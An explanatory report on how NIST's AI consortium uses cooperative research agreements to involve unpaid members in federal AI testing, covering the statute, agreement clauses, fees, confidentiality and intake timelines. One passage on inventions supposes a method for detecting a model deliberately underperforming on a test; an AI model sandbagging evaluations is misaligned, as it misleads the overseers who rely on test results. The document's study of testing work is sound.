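# Research consortium agreements as a route into US government AI testing without procurement

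## What is a research consortium agreement, and why would a testing agency use one?

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a contract under which a US federal laboratory and an outside party do research together. The laboratory can contribute staff, facilities and equipment, but it cannot pay its partner. When many organisations each sign the same agreement with one laboratory and work on a shared problem, they form a research consortium. Since 2024 the US government has used this arrangement to involve companies, universities and non-profit groups in its work on testing artificial intelligence (AI) without buying anything from them.

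The laboratory is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce that works on measurement and technical standards. A small centre within NIST tests advanced AI models. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The consortium is the group of outside organisations that NIST recruited alongside the centre. It was first called the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) and has been the NIST AI Consortium since 29 May 2026. It had more than 200 members when NIST (2024) announced its launch in February 2024, and it grew to about 280, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI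 consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

The arrangement's value to AI testing depends on what the unpaid members delivered, how quickly NIST could bring them in, and what an agreement of this kind cannot legally buy. What the members delivered is the hardest to judge because NIST did so little of the work in public. FedScoop noted that, as of May 2026, the agency had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

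### What testing a model takes

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Anyone can query a model that is already on sale, but the public version has safeguards. If it refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the evaluator can't tell whether it knows how. Government testers therefore want access to models before release and with the safeguards reduced. Developers frequently supply such versions, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre's May 2026 announcement of agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Such testing requires cleared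 staff and secure rooms.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and writing one for a specialist subject requires specialists. For example, it takes a working biologist to tell whether a model's laboratory protocol would succeed or merely looks right. Red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model fail or do harm, requires people with different skills.

Agents, AI systems that carry out many steps without a person prompting each one, are harder to score. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher quoted by the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods checked only whether the final booking was right. An agent can pass that check and still have made a large mistake on the way, so the evaluator has to review every step. There is still no standard process for this. Evaluations also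 take staff time at every stage, and they take computing power because a model's result on one run of a task is a poor guide to its result on the next.

NIST's centre has little to spend on any of it. The Associated Press put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and reported that staff had left, that it had no permanent leader and that it had stopped publishing its research. Sixteen days after that story, however, the centre released a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for public comment. ("SI" is super intelligence, President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI; uplift is the extra ability a person gains from a model's help.) The centre therefore still issues guidance on method, but members of Congress had been asking since August about its reports on how safely particular AI systems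 performed.

A budget figure from 2026 cannot explain a decision NIST made in 2023, but the agency said at the time that it would depend on others. President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 had assigned it several tasks, including producing guidance on generative AI and content authentication, benchmarks for auditing AI capabilities, and environments for testing AI systems. In its call for collaborators three days later, NIST (2023) said it would "rely heavily on engagement with industry" and other interested parties for this work.

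NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the notice that opened the consortium to applicants, lists what NIST hoped to get from members. NIST expected them to bring expertise in fields from red-teaming and test methods to psychometrics (the measurement of mental abilities and traits) and economic analysis. It also asked for models, data or products, infrastructure to support joint projects, and space to host researchers and workshops. On paper, that covers nearly everything an evaluation needs. But an organisation could qualify by offering a dataset or a few engineers' time, and nothing in the notice obliged a developer to hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards off. The centre made separate agreements with developers for that kind of access.

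### The statute behind the agreement

Congress created the CRADA in the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 20 October 1986, in a provision that is now section 3710a of title 15 of the U.S. Code. The Act was meant to move inventions from government laboratories into industry, and much of the text accordingly concerns patents. A laboratory must offer its partner the option of an exclusive licence, within an agreed field of use, on inventions that laboratory employees make in the joint work. Laboratory directors must also prefer US-based firms that agree to manufacture the resulting products substantially in the United States. The statutory definition of a CRADA is broad enough to cover testing a chatbot for dangerous knowledge, although such testing is quite different from a firm and a laboratory developing a product together.

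Subsection (d)(1) defines a CRADA as an agreement between one or more federal laboratories and one or more non-federal parties. The government, through its laboratories, may provide staff, services, premises, equipment, intellectual property or other resources, with or without reimbursement, but it may not provide "funds to non-Federal parties". The non-federal parties may provide any of the same resources as well as funds. All contributions must go toward specified research or development efforts that are consistent with the laboratory's missions.

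Money can therefore go only from the partner to the government. A laboratory may use a partner's funds to hire people for the joint work outside the agency's usual limits on headcount, which is attractive to a small office. NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009), a guidance page for prospective partners that the agency updated in 2025, says that the work can take place at NIST, at the partner's laboratory or at both, but that NIST "cannot provide funds" to its collaborators. This is a drawback for a university department or a small firm, because if its staff spend a month writing test questions for a federal consortium, it or an outside funder has to pay for their time.

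Congress also made these agreements fairly easy to use. Partners can include companies, universities, foundations, other non-profits, and state and local governments. An agency may let the director of a government-run laboratory make the agreement on its behalf. If the head of the agency wants the chance to block or change it, the agreement must allow 30 days for that.

Under the definition, the term CRADA "does not include a procurement contract or cooperative agreement". A cooperative agreement, despite the similar name, is a form of federal award in which an agency supports outside work for a public purpose and takes a substantial part in it. Under another provision of the U.S. Code, *Using procurement contracts* (2021), an agency must use a procurement contract when its principal purpose is to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit or use.

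Suppose the centre wants 500 test questions on virology by March. If it buys them, it writes a specification, pays a supplier under federal acquisition rules, and can hold the supplier to the specification and the date. Under a CRADA, the centre and a university might instead research together how to write virology questions that separate real expertise from fluent guessing. The university would contribute its virologists' time and the centre its own staff, and both would have a use for the findings. The project might well produce 500 questions, but the centre would not have ordered them. An exchange of services for something other than cash can still be a procurement if the government's main aim is to get the services, because the procurement provision covers acquisition by "purchase, lease, or barter". Courts and federal auditors have had to rule on where that line falls in practice.

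### One text, many signatures

The definition allows "one or more" parties on each side, so a CRADA can cover a group as well as a pair. Congress also told laboratory directors to give special consideration to consortia that include small firms. NIST has offered both two-party and group agreements for decades. On a web page archived in 2004, it distinguished a CRADA on a project of mutual interest from a consortium that works on an "industry-wide technical problem or need".

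Each member of a NIST consortium signs its own copy of a standard agreement with NIST, which writes the text. A clause on equal treatment links the copies. In the agreement for a food measurement consortium that NIST announced in May 2026, each signatory joins on the understanding that the same terms will bind every other member that can legally enter into a CRADA. NIST had used nearly the same sentence for a dietary supplements consortium in December 2024. An organisation that cannot legally sign a CRADA may still take part in the AI consortium under a different type of agreement, at NIST's discretion.

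To keep their terms identical, members also have to change them together. The agreement that NIST's cybersecurity centre uses for its own consortia lets NIST propose the same modification to every member, and all of them must then adopt it. When NIST widened the AI consortium's scope in May 2026, it told existing members that they did not have to reapply but must sign an amendment (NIST, 2026). By the end of July, it had sent a draft to every original member with an active agreement, according to its *AI Consortium FAQs*.

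A shared agreement saves the agency work because its staff maintain one text for about 280 members, instead of as many as 280 separate agreements. But a company that wants special terms on, say, secrecy or ownership of the results cannot expect NIST to rewrite the common text for it. Such a company would do better to seek a one-to-one research agreement, whose terms it can negotiate with NIST.

NIST had long used research consortia before it turned to AI. As of August 2023, about ten weeks before the AI notice, NIST listed among its active consortia one on genome editing and more than a dozen projects at the cybersecurity centre, including one on wireless infusion pumps, which deliver drugs at a controlled rate. Most of the groups on that list studied a fairly narrow subject, whereas the AI consortium's founding notice set out nine lines of work, from benchmarks for potentially harmful capabilities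 to the authentication of digital content and the skills of the AI workforce. The first members ranged from some of the country's largest companies to start-ups, academic teams and civil society groups, and NIST had one standard agreement to offer them.

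## What does a member agree to when it signs?

In December 2023 NIST published an evaluation copy of the consortium agreement so applicants could read the terms before joining. NIST linked to it from the consortium's web page.

Most of the text is standard NIST wording. Many of the clauses appear almost unchanged in NIST's 2026 agreement for its food measurement consortium. The biggest differences are that the AI agreement has an annual fee and that members of the food consortium agree not to exchange proprietary information with NIST.

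The AI agreement ends in January 2029, five years after the consortium began work. An organisation that signed late in 2026 would get a little over two years, unless NIST has since moved the date.

### The work and the people who do it

Under clause 3.2, a member must make "reasonable efforts" to carry out its part of the research plan, which means a genuine attempt but not a guaranteed result. Suppose a university offers to help write a set of chemistry tasks and its only suitable chemist then takes another job. As long as the university tried, NIST would have a hard time showing a breach, and NIST has no payment to withhold. A testing agency with a deadline can't rely on this commitment. But few companies would guarantee the outcome of research that nobody is paying them to do, so a stricter clause would probably have kept many of them out.

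Clause 3.3 includes the statutory ban on payments to members. Members mostly contribute in kind, providing staff time, data, software or equipment instead of money.

By July 2026 NIST was requiring every member to name in its agreement each person who contributes, including anyone who helps informally or briefly, and anyone who assists with the research without dealing with NIST or the other members. A new colleague can't take part until NIST has returned a signed amendment naming that person. This is stricter than it needs to be. In the food consortium, a member changes its project team with a form that does not count as an amendment, and someone without the authority to bind the organisation can sign it.

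Clause 3.4 concerns contractors, the outside firms or research groups that NIST may pay to do some of the consortium's work. An unpaid member's engineer may therefore work alongside a contractor's engineer who is on a federal contract. The ban on funds applies to what NIST gives members under the research agreement, not to its ordinary contracts. In the food agreement, the member allows NIST to share its contributions and information with contractors, and NIST accepts no responsibility for any loss that results from the contractors' use of them. The agreement's appendix identifies the contractors, and a member can ask for an updated list of their staff. An AI company would want to read that list before it sent anything valuable, since a firm that NIST pays to evaluate models may also work for the company's rivals.

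Clauses 3.6 and 3.7 organise the members into working groups and give NIST the final say. The 2023 plan had five groups:

- Risk management for generative AI, on how organisations should handle the risks of systems that produce text, images and other content.
- Synthetic content, on ways to label and detect AI-generated material and trace where it came from.
- Capability evaluations, on benchmarks and test environments for abilities that could cause harm, for example in biology or cybersecurity.
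- Red-teaming, on procedures that developers can follow with their own models.
- Safety and security, on the management of dual-use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that someone could turn to seriously harmful ends.

The third and fourth groups come closest to testing models, but the plan was for their members to write guidance and build tests. NIST replaced the five groups with six task groups in its 2026 plan.

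### The fee

Clause 3.5 sets a membership fee of $1,000 a year. NIST did not mention money in its November 2023 notice, so applicants could not have learned of the fee from it.

The institute's own funding was uncertain in early 2024. In January, a bipartisan group of senators requested $10 million to help establish it, but a month later VentureBeat reported that the request's status was unclear. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine learning ethics team, told VentureBeat that the executive order was an "unfunded mandate".

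The fee could not have done much about that. If all of the roughly 280 members paid, it would raise $280,000 a year, or 2.8% of the $10 million that the Associated Press reported as the centre's yearly allocation. That might pay for one or two technical staff. The money also might not go to the centre, because the consortium belongs to NIST as a whole.

Members' time could easily be worth far more than the fee. If each of the 280 members lent one specialist for two weeks a year, at a cost to the employer of $4,000 a week, the total would be $2.24 million, eight times what the fee could raise. These figures are only illustrative, and they assume that every member contributes work NIST can use. But they show why NIST would lose more from a member that didn't do its share of the work than from one that didn't pay its fee.

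It is not clear whether NIST collected the fee. VentureBeat reported in February 2024, when the consortium opened, that participants "are required to pay a $1000 annual fee", but this doesn't show that anyone paid. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), last updated in June 2025, has nothing about a fee, and no invoices or receipts appear to be public.

It is just as uncertain whether the 2026 amendment keeps the fee. NIST's joining page, updated in October 2026, lists what members must contribute and does not mention money, but the 2023 notice also left out the fee when the template contained it. The food agreement has no fee in its membership article, which shows that NIST does not charge in every consortium, but not whether it charges in this one. NIST gives the current AI template only to applicants who qualify, so an organisation that is thinking of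 joining should ask about the fee before it budgets for membership. For most applicants, though, $1,000 will matter much less than the staff time.

### Secrets

Members of an AI consortium may hold unreleased models, private test questions and records of how a system failed. Clauses 4.1 and 4.2 set the terms on which NIST can receive such proprietary information.

NIST's usual definition of proprietary information is narrower than many companies would expect. In the food agreement, it covers scientific, business or financial information that someone developed "exclusively at private expense". It excludes information that the government already had, that became public through no fault of the government, or that the member disclosed to a third party without a duty of confidentiality. A dataset that a university built partly with a federal grant would not qualify, nor would test questions that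 a company had emailed to an outside laboratory without a confidentiality agreement.

Federal law, in section 3710a, also forbids the government to disclose trade secrets, or confidential commercial or financial information, that it obtains from a partner under a CRADA. A journalist or competitor therefore could not get the information from NIST through a freedom of information request. The prohibition binds only the government, so a member that shows its private test questions to another member must rely on the consortium agreement, or on a separate confidentiality agreement between the two, to keep them confidential.

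The protection does not cover the application. In the 2023 notice, NIST asked applicants to leave proprietary information out of their letters of interest and warned that it would not treat anything in them as proprietary. The joining page from October 2026 has the same warning.

Information that the government itself produces during the joint work is a harder case. Imagine that NIST runs a member's unreleased model through a set of tasks and records where it fails. The member did not supply those records, but they could damage it. Section 3710a allows a laboratory to withhold such material for up to five years if it would have been a trade secret or confidential business information had it come from the partner. NIST made full use of that power in the food agreement, where it may not release protected information of this kind for five years without the member's written permission. Protection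 on those terms would make a developer more willing to join in, but it could also keep an unflattering test result from the public for longer than most AI models stay in use. (A separate clause, 4.6, excludes national security matters.)

### Results and publication

NIST promised in 2023 that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". Under clauses 4.4 and 4.5, NIST and the members pool their findings and publish them jointly, after members have had 30 days to review the draft.

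The food agreement defines research results as all the recorded data that the member or NIST first produces in carrying out the research plan. Each side gives its data to the other, and NIST then combines the results of all the members. Every member has at least 30 days to check the draft publication for proprietary information. A member could insist that NIST take out a trade secret, but the clause gives it no power to block publication on the grounds that its product did badly.

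In return, members give up some freedom to publish. Until the joint results are out, a member of the food consortium may share its own results only with NIST and other members. Afterwards it may publish them separately if it mentions the consortium. The clause sets no date by which NIST must publish, so a member with a finished paper could wait a long time for a joint report that dozens of other organisations are still working on. That delay may be tolerable in food research, but a finding about one generation of AI models may be out of date within months.

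These rules apply to research results. The 2026 amendment also restricts what members can say in public about the consortium itself.

### Inventions and property

Clause 5.1 puts inventions in the public domain, so members give up the exclusive licence that the statute would otherwise offer them. If two members and a NIST scientist develop a new way to detect that a model is deliberately underperforming on a test, none of them can patent it, and a company that never joined can use it for free.

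The food agreement reconciles this rule with NIST's duty to offer the licence by having the member acknowledge, when it signs, that NIST has made the offer and that the member declines it. The rule makes sense for a group trying to establish common methods, because a patented test would be awkward to adopt as a standard. A company with a promising commercial idea has good reason to develop it elsewhere.

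Test questions, scoring guides, reports and much else that an AI testing group produces will be writing rather than inventions, and the law protects writing through copyright. US copyright does not cover what federal employees write as part of their jobs. The parties to the food agreement promise not to seek or enforce copyright in any other work they author under the research plan.

Clause 5.2 covers property that members owned before joining. Members keep ownership of what they contribute, but NIST's standard terms give others the right to use it. In the food agreement, a member lets NIST and the rest of the federal government use its contributions for the consortium's purposes, and lets other members do the same "as NIST determines necessary". The member therefore gives up some control over who handles its property. Users may not sell, pass on, modify or reverse engineer contributed equipment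 and material unless the agreement expressly allows it.

### Leaving, and who pays if something goes wrong

Either side can end the agreement on 30 days' notice under clause 6.2. In the food agreement, neither needs a reason. A developer that loses interest, or a non-profit that runs out of money, can leave a month after giving notice, even if the working group was relying on it. The food agreement also allows NIST to terminate immediately if a foreign company or government takes control of a member. A start-up that expects a foreign buyer should check whether its own agreement has an equivalent term.

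Equipment goes back to the member at the end, and under the food agreement the member bears the risk and expense of returning it. Information is harder to return, because NIST can delete a file of test questions, but the people who worked with it will remember what kinds of questions it contained.

Clause 7.2 is an indemnity, in which the member promises to cover the government's losses. Federal agencies can't ordinarily give an open-ended indemnity in return, since it might commit them to spend money that Congress has not appropriated. State universities often struggle with this kind of clause because state law limits their power to take on someone else's liabilities. For a small organisation, the indemnity may deserve more of its lawyer's attention than any other term in the agreement, including the fee.

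Under clause 7.3, neither side gives a warranty. If one member contributes a scoring program with a bug and another member publishes the wrong scores as a result, the second member can't claim that the first had guaranteed the program. The same applies to anything NIST supplies. This is reasonable for research software shared for free, but it means users have to check the tools themselves.

### An example: a private benchmark and two researchers

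A hypothetical non-profit that evaluates AI models has written a benchmark of 300 tasks that measure whether an AI agent can break into a computer network. (METR, a real organisation of this kind, is on the page where NIST collected statements from current and provisional members.) The non-profit has kept the tasks private because once they are online with their solutions, developers may accidentally train on them, which would make the scores much less meaningful. It wants to bring the benchmark and two researchers to the working group on capability evaluations.

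The applicant's letter of interest should describe the benchmark in general terms and leave out the tasks, because NIST will not keep it confidential. If NIST accepts the application, the agreement will name the two researchers. Under rules NIST has since published, a third colleague who spends an afternoon fixing the scoring program must also be named.

Who may see the benchmark depends on how the non-profit contributes it. If it sends NIST the full set of tasks, the NIST staff on the project can see them. Under NIST's standard terms, its contractors and any other members that NIST decides need access can see them too. Those members might include developers whose models the benchmark is supposed to test. The public can't see the benchmark if it counts as proprietary, but the non-profit may have trouble showing that it does. If a federal grant paid for some of the tasks, the non-profit did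 not develop them exclusively at private expense. The statute also protects only trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information, so an organisation that has never sold its benchmark might have to argue that the tasks are commercial.

The non-profit could avoid most of this by keeping the tasks on its own computers. The two researchers would run models on them and give the working group the scores, a description of the method, and perhaps ten sample tasks that the non-profit is willing to give up. The working group would learn less, since nobody else could check the other 290 tasks for mistakes, but the benchmark would remain usable.

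The non-profit owns the 300 original tasks throughout. Signing the agreement does not transfer them to NIST, and if the non-profit leaves, it takes them with it.

Suppose the two researchers spend the spring writing 100 new tasks with NIST staff and engineers from two other members. Nobody can patent any invention from this work. If copyright follows the same rule as in the food agreement, nobody can stop anyone else from using the new tasks either, so both the non-profit and a competitor could add them to their products. The non-profit would therefore want to keep careful records of which tasks it wrote before it joined, and to avoid rewriting old tasks in the working group, because an improved version might count as joint work.

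The scores and findings from the joint work go through the 30-day review before publication. If NIST circulates a draft report on 1 March, members have until at least 31 March to ask for the removal of proprietary information. Under the food agreement's terms, the non-profit would have to wait for the joint report to appear before publishing a separate paper on its own results, even if its researchers had finished writing in January. The original benchmark is not a result of the consortium's work, so the non-profit can publish it at any time, although doing so would give up the secrecy that made the tasks useful as a test.

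## How quickly could members be brought in?

The non-profit with the private benchmark must wait for NIST to open applications, select it, sign an agreement with it and start the research before its two researchers can do any work for the consortium. In the winter of 2023–24, NIST announced more than 200 members only 98 days after it first asked for them. Organisations that missed that intake waited more than two years for another chance to apply.

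### The first intake

NIST published its call for members on 2 November 2023. A letter of interest had to explain the organisation's role, the expertise it would bring and the products, data or other technical resources it would use. NIST said it would select from complete letters, first come, first served. Joint work would begin once the letters covered all the skills NIST needed, but not within the first 30 days.

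The evaluation copy of the agreement followed on 15 December, 43 days after the notice. Organisations that applied before then may not have seen the contract, unless NIST had already sent them the template. Applications closed on 15 January 2024, after 75 days by NIST's count. NIST had received over 600 letters by then. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the consortium on 8 February, 24 days after the deadline.

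That left little time for legal review. A company that first read the agreement on 15 December had 55 days, including the Christmas holidays, to complete its review before the announcement, and a company that applied on the last day had 24. Lawyers can easily spend longer than that on a research contract when they can negotiate the terms, but here they mostly had to decide whether to sign.

The research may have begun before the announcement. NIST dates the start of the consortium's work to January 2024, 60 to 90 days after the notice. It isn't clear what members did that month, since NIST was still accepting applications during the first half of it. The date may mark only the formal start of the agreement.

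It is also unclear whether every organisation that Raimondo announced had signed an agreement. NIST's published list of inaugural members has about 225 entries, including Humane Intelligence twice. Five entries are labelled "Provisional Member": the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, the Coalition for Health AI, Lucid Privacy Group, Stability AI and Thomson Reuters. NIST did not define the label. It most likely means that NIST had accepted these organisations but had not finished their agreements, because every organisation it selected still had to sign one.

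The University of Illinois seems to have gone through the same stage. According to Grainger College of Engineering's *Information and Intelligence Group Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium*, Illinois joined as a provisional member on 8 February, and the college announced its participation later. Illinois is not on NIST's list, so the consortium may have had more than five provisional members at launch.

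If the label means an unfinished agreement, about 220 organisations had completed theirs by 8 February, which would be very fast for a federal agency. But NIST has not published any signature dates, so the 98 days between the notice and the announcement may not be how long it took everyone to sign.

### Who joined

Most of the first members were not AI testers. Nearly 40 of the entries, or about one in six, were universities or parts of universities. The list also included the four largest accounting firms, several major banks, the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, the seed company Beck's Superior Hybrids and the New York Public Library. California and Kansas each joined through a state technology office. The AI developers included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Elon Musk's xAI.

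Only a small share of the members specialised in testing advanced models, but these included some of the best-known groups in the field. METR, Apollo Research, FAR AI and Redwood Research all study how advanced AI systems might behave dangerously. SecureBio and Gryphon Scientific brought knowledge of biological threats, which NIST would need for virology questions like those described earlier. NIST listed all of these specialists within 98 days, so the first intake worked well for them at least.

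Not every member could have signed the standard agreement. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, a listed member, is a federal agency and presumably joined under one of the separate agreements for organisations that can't sign a CRADA. Members also came from abroad. Citadel AI, which makes software for testing AI systems, described itself as a start-up from Japan in the statements NIST collected from "current and provisional members".

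After the launch, NIST kept admitting organisations that had applied before the deadline. NIST (2026) reported more than 290 members in a presentation to its outside advisory committee on 27 March 2026. Two months later, NIST (2026) reported more than 280 in the notice that reopened applications. Some members may have left in between, or the notice may have used an older count.

Even on the higher figure, the consortium had gained only about 65 members since the launch, an average of one every 12 days, compared with more than two a day between the notice and the launch. NIST has not said when the 65 joined, so it may have admitted most of them in a few months and then stopped.

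More than half of the 600 letters had not led to membership by March 2026. NIST has not explained why. It may have turned down some applicants, and others may have lost interest or rejected the terms. Some organisations may also have sent more than one letter, in which case the true acceptance rate was higher.

### More than two years without an opening

NIST said in its 2023 notice that it would accept letters "on an ongoing basis", but it also reserved the right to announce that it had finished selecting members. It closed applications after 75 days. A company that read the notice in November and planned to apply in the spring would have been too late.

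Applications stayed closed for 865 days, from 15 January 2024 to 29 May 2026. An organisation founded in February 2024 to test AI models could not apply until it was more than two years old.

Some organisations that had applied on time may have waited nearly as long for an answer. On an FAQ page last updated on 5 June 2025, 507 days after the deadline, NIST said that organisations with letters on file were still eligible and that it would tell them whether it had selected or declined them. NIST may have left an old answer in place when it updated another part of the page, but applicants without a decision had no better information.

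The closure was long because NIST was reconsidering the consortium's purpose under a new administration. The time needed to process an agreement had little to do with it. On 23 July 2025, the White House released its AI Action Plan, which directed NIST to convene the consortium. NIST published the new notice 310 days later. In between, it created the web page for the application form in December 2025 and listed a "re-envisioned" consortium among its upcoming work in the March 2026 presentation.

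Using one agreement for everyone may have made this worse. If NIST had admitted 50 organisations in 2025 under the old text, it would have had to send amendments to all 50 a year later. With a separate agreement for each partner, it could have signed up a university in 2025 without considering what the other 280 members had agreed to. NIST seems to have wanted to move faster, since it ended the March presentation by asking its advisers how to speed up partnerships and the recruitment of AI researchers.

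### The second intake

NIST estimates that the application form takes about five minutes, including reading the instructions and gathering the information. It asks for the organisation's details, a principal investigator (the lead researcher and main contact), the expertise on offer and the members of the project team. An applicant that hasn't chosen a team can type "UNKNOWN". Deciding whether to join and whom to offer would take most organisations far longer than filling out the form.

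Individuals can't apply. An independent researcher skilled at breaking AI models would first have to join a member organisation, or set up a legal entity and apply through that. Organisations outside the United States can apply, and NIST has said it encourages them to.

NIST screens every applicant before inviting it to sign. It has not said what it checks or how long the checks take, only that it follows its internal procedures. The 2023 notice did not mention screening, although NIST may well have done some. A foreign company, or one with foreign investors, might reasonably expect longer checks.

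NIST planned to begin its first review within 60 days of the notice, by 28 July 2026, and to hold later reviews about twice a year. It gave no end date for reviews. As in 2023, it promised to select members first come, first served, but the order of applications matters less when NIST reviews them in batches. Organisations that applied on 30 May and 20 June could both have waited for the same review to start. An organisation that just missed a review could wait about six months for the next one.

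There is little public evidence of how long the process took. Gray Swan, an AI security company, announced on 12 November 2026 that it had joined, 167 days (about five and a half months) after the notice. The company did not say when it applied or signed. Its application process took at most those 167 days, and less if it applied after the first day or delayed its announcement. Other organisations that joined in 2026 are hard to identify, partly because the amended agreement limits what members can say about the consortium.

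Existing members had an advantage because they only had to sign an amendment that NIST had already sent them. NIST expected the consortium's work to "resume in earnest in August 2026", between 64 and 94 days after the notice. If the first review started as late as NIST's timetable allowed, a new applicant would have had at most five weeks to complete review, screening and signature before the end of August. Most organisations at the new task groups' early meetings were therefore likely to be ones that had applied in 2023 or early 2024.

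### From signature to work

The agreement must name every contributor, which should not delay a new member that has just listed its team. An older member's list could be more than two years out of date, and many of the engineers and researchers on it may have changed jobs.

If a member's principal investigator had changed, the member had to ask NIST for a corrected draft of the 2026 amendment before signing it. If anyone else on the team had changed, NIST would issue a second amendment, but only after it had finished the current round of amendments for all members.

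A university might still have its principal investigator but have lost its two other researchers since 2024. If it signs the 2026 amendment in the first week of August and wants to replace them, it has to wait for NIST to complete the current round, which covers more than 280 organisations, some with new names or owners, and then for its own second amendment. In the meantime, the university is a full member of a consortium whose work has resumed, but it can send only the principal investigator.

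Members may have to wait longer to start sensitive work. NIST reserved the right to create separate groups for national security research, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*, a summary of the 2026 notice. NIST alone would decide which members could take part, and those members would have to meet extra security requirements. NIST planned to set the requirements for classified work only after the launch. A company that joined to help test models for knowledge of chemical weapons could therefore finish the ordinary steps and still be unable to start.

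### How long research agreements take elsewhere

The most useful figures on ordinary research agreements are more than 30 years old. GAO, Congress's audit office, collected them from several federal laboratories for *Opportunities to Improve DOE's CRADAs* (1994), which compared NIST, the Army and the Department of Energy. The auditors measured the time from a company's first expression of interest until the laboratory had every approval and could begin work, so the figures combine selection, signature and the approvals that follow.

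A more recent figure comes from Sandia National Laboratories, part of the Department of Energy. Sandia ran a pilot in which low-risk projects used a "master scope of work", a general description of the research prepared in advance. R&D World reported the share of the pilot's agreements that Sandia completed within 30 days, but not when the 30 days began.

The closest comparison to the AI consortium is NIST's food measurement consortium. NIST published that consortium's notice on 27 May 2026, two days before the new AI notice, and set a start date in advance.

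| Agreement | What the figure measures | Time |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, one partner, 1991–92 | First interest to start of work | About 1.5 months |
| Army, one partner, 1991–92 | First interest to start of work | About 3 months |
| Energy Department laboratories run by contractors, one partner, 1991–92 | First interest to start of work | About 7.5 months |
| Sandia pilot, low-risk projects | Completion of the agreement | 30 days or less in 78% of cases |
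| Food consortium, 2026 | Public notice to planned start | 90 days |
| AI consortium, first intake | Public notice to announcement of members | 98 days |
| AI consortium, second intake | Public notice to Gray Swan's announcement | 167 days |

The three consortium figures are counted from a public notice, so they include time when organisations were still deciding whether to apply. An organisation that applied to the AI consortium in January 2024 and appeared on the February list waited less than six weeks. This is about as fast as NIST's average for a single partner in the early 1990s, even though this time NIST was handling hundreds of applications at once.

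The advantage of a consortium is clearer from the number of agreements. According to GAO, NIST put 142 cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) into effect over fiscal years 1991 and 1992. In 2024, NIST announced more than 200 members of a single consortium in just over three months. NIST is a different agency today, and some of those members were provisional, but it could hardly have negotiated 200 separate contracts in that time.

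The food consortium's planned timetable of 90 days suggests that about three months is normal for a NIST consortium, but it does not show how long the members took to sign. NIST scheduled the start for 25 August 2026 and said it would keep accepting letters afterwards. As with the AI consortium, anyone who contributes has to be on a list of participants. Letters to the food consortium had to name the expected participants, including laboratory analysts. This is more work than typing "UNKNOWN", but it could save time when NIST draws up the agreement. The food notice did not mention twice-yearly reviews, so a late applicant may not have to wait for the next batch to be reviewed.

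Working with groups isn't always fast, as the Department of Energy found in the early 1990s. It negotiated with industry bodies such as the American Textile Partnership over what it sometimes called "umbrella" agreements. These set general terms for a whole industry, but each laboratory then had to negotiate its own CRADAs before any research could start. GAO blamed these talks for part of the department's delay. The NIST consortium avoids the second negotiation because each member signs the final contract straight away.

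The department also made most projects compete for headquarters money, with several layers of review. NIST had no such competition, and its laboratories could choose their own partners with few approvals. Congress added to the difference by requiring the contractor-run laboratories to submit two documents for each project, one with a 90-day review limit and the other with a 30-day limit. Energy Department officials were already simplifying the process by the time GAO published its report, so the 7.5 months shouldn't be taken as typical of the department today. Delays remained a concern, so Harrer, Cejka and colleagues (2011) set out in *Agreement Execution Process Study* to measure them across the department's laboratories and to collect practices that reduced them.

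### Many members or one urgent partner

Once NIST has a standard agreement, each extra member requires some screening and paperwork but no negotiation, and hundreds of organisations can read and sign it at the same time.

A ready-made consortium agreement helps NIST much less when it needs only one organisation. The applicant still has to wait for the next review and can't change a problematic term. For the single-partner agreements in GAO's study, NIST's staff started from a model and put together each contract from clauses the agency had already approved, so they could adapt the terms to the partner. At the Department of Energy, however, partners that wanted to change certain fixed wording in the early model had to accept a delay.

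Suppose that in mid-September 2026 the centre learns that a new model is unusually good at attacking the control systems of water plants. The people best able to write a test for this are at a five-person firm outside the consortium. The firm could apply that afternoon, but if the first review began in June and NIST holds two a year, the next would begin around December, with screening and signature after that. A one-to-one research agreement, made at the pace of the early 1990s, would be ready around the start of November. NIST may well be slower now, particularly if it has to vet the firm's staff, but the firm would not have to wait for the next review.

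If the firm had joined in 2024 and signed the amendment, the engineers named in its agreement could begin that week, as long as the task fell within the consortium's research plan. But if the firm had hired its water specialist over the summer, that person would still have to wait for another amendment.

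## What did unpaid membership deliver to testing work?

Signing up members quickly helps a testing agency only if they give it something useful. As far as the public record shows, consortium members mostly gave NIST advice on how to test AI models and manage their risks. NIST has described some of that advice in outline. There appears to be no public record of members testing a model through the consortium, or lending NIST a model or computing power for a test.

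The table orders kinds of help by how close they come to an actual test, using the example of a NIST test of whether a new model could guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus. It starts with the help furthest from that test and ends with the test itself. "Documented" means NIST has described work that members did. "Claimed" means NIST has listed a contribution without saying who made it.

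| Contribution | In the virus example | Public record for the consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on guidance | A biologist tells NIST that its draft guidelines ignore hands-on laboratory skill | Documented: findings on a reporting template for NIST's generative AI guidance |
| Shared methods | Biologists and developers agree on how to score the model's answers | Documented in outline: presentations on chemical and biological misuse and on safeguards |
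| Test tasks or benchmarks | A university writes 100 questions about growing viruses | Claimed: one line on a NIST slide from 2026 |
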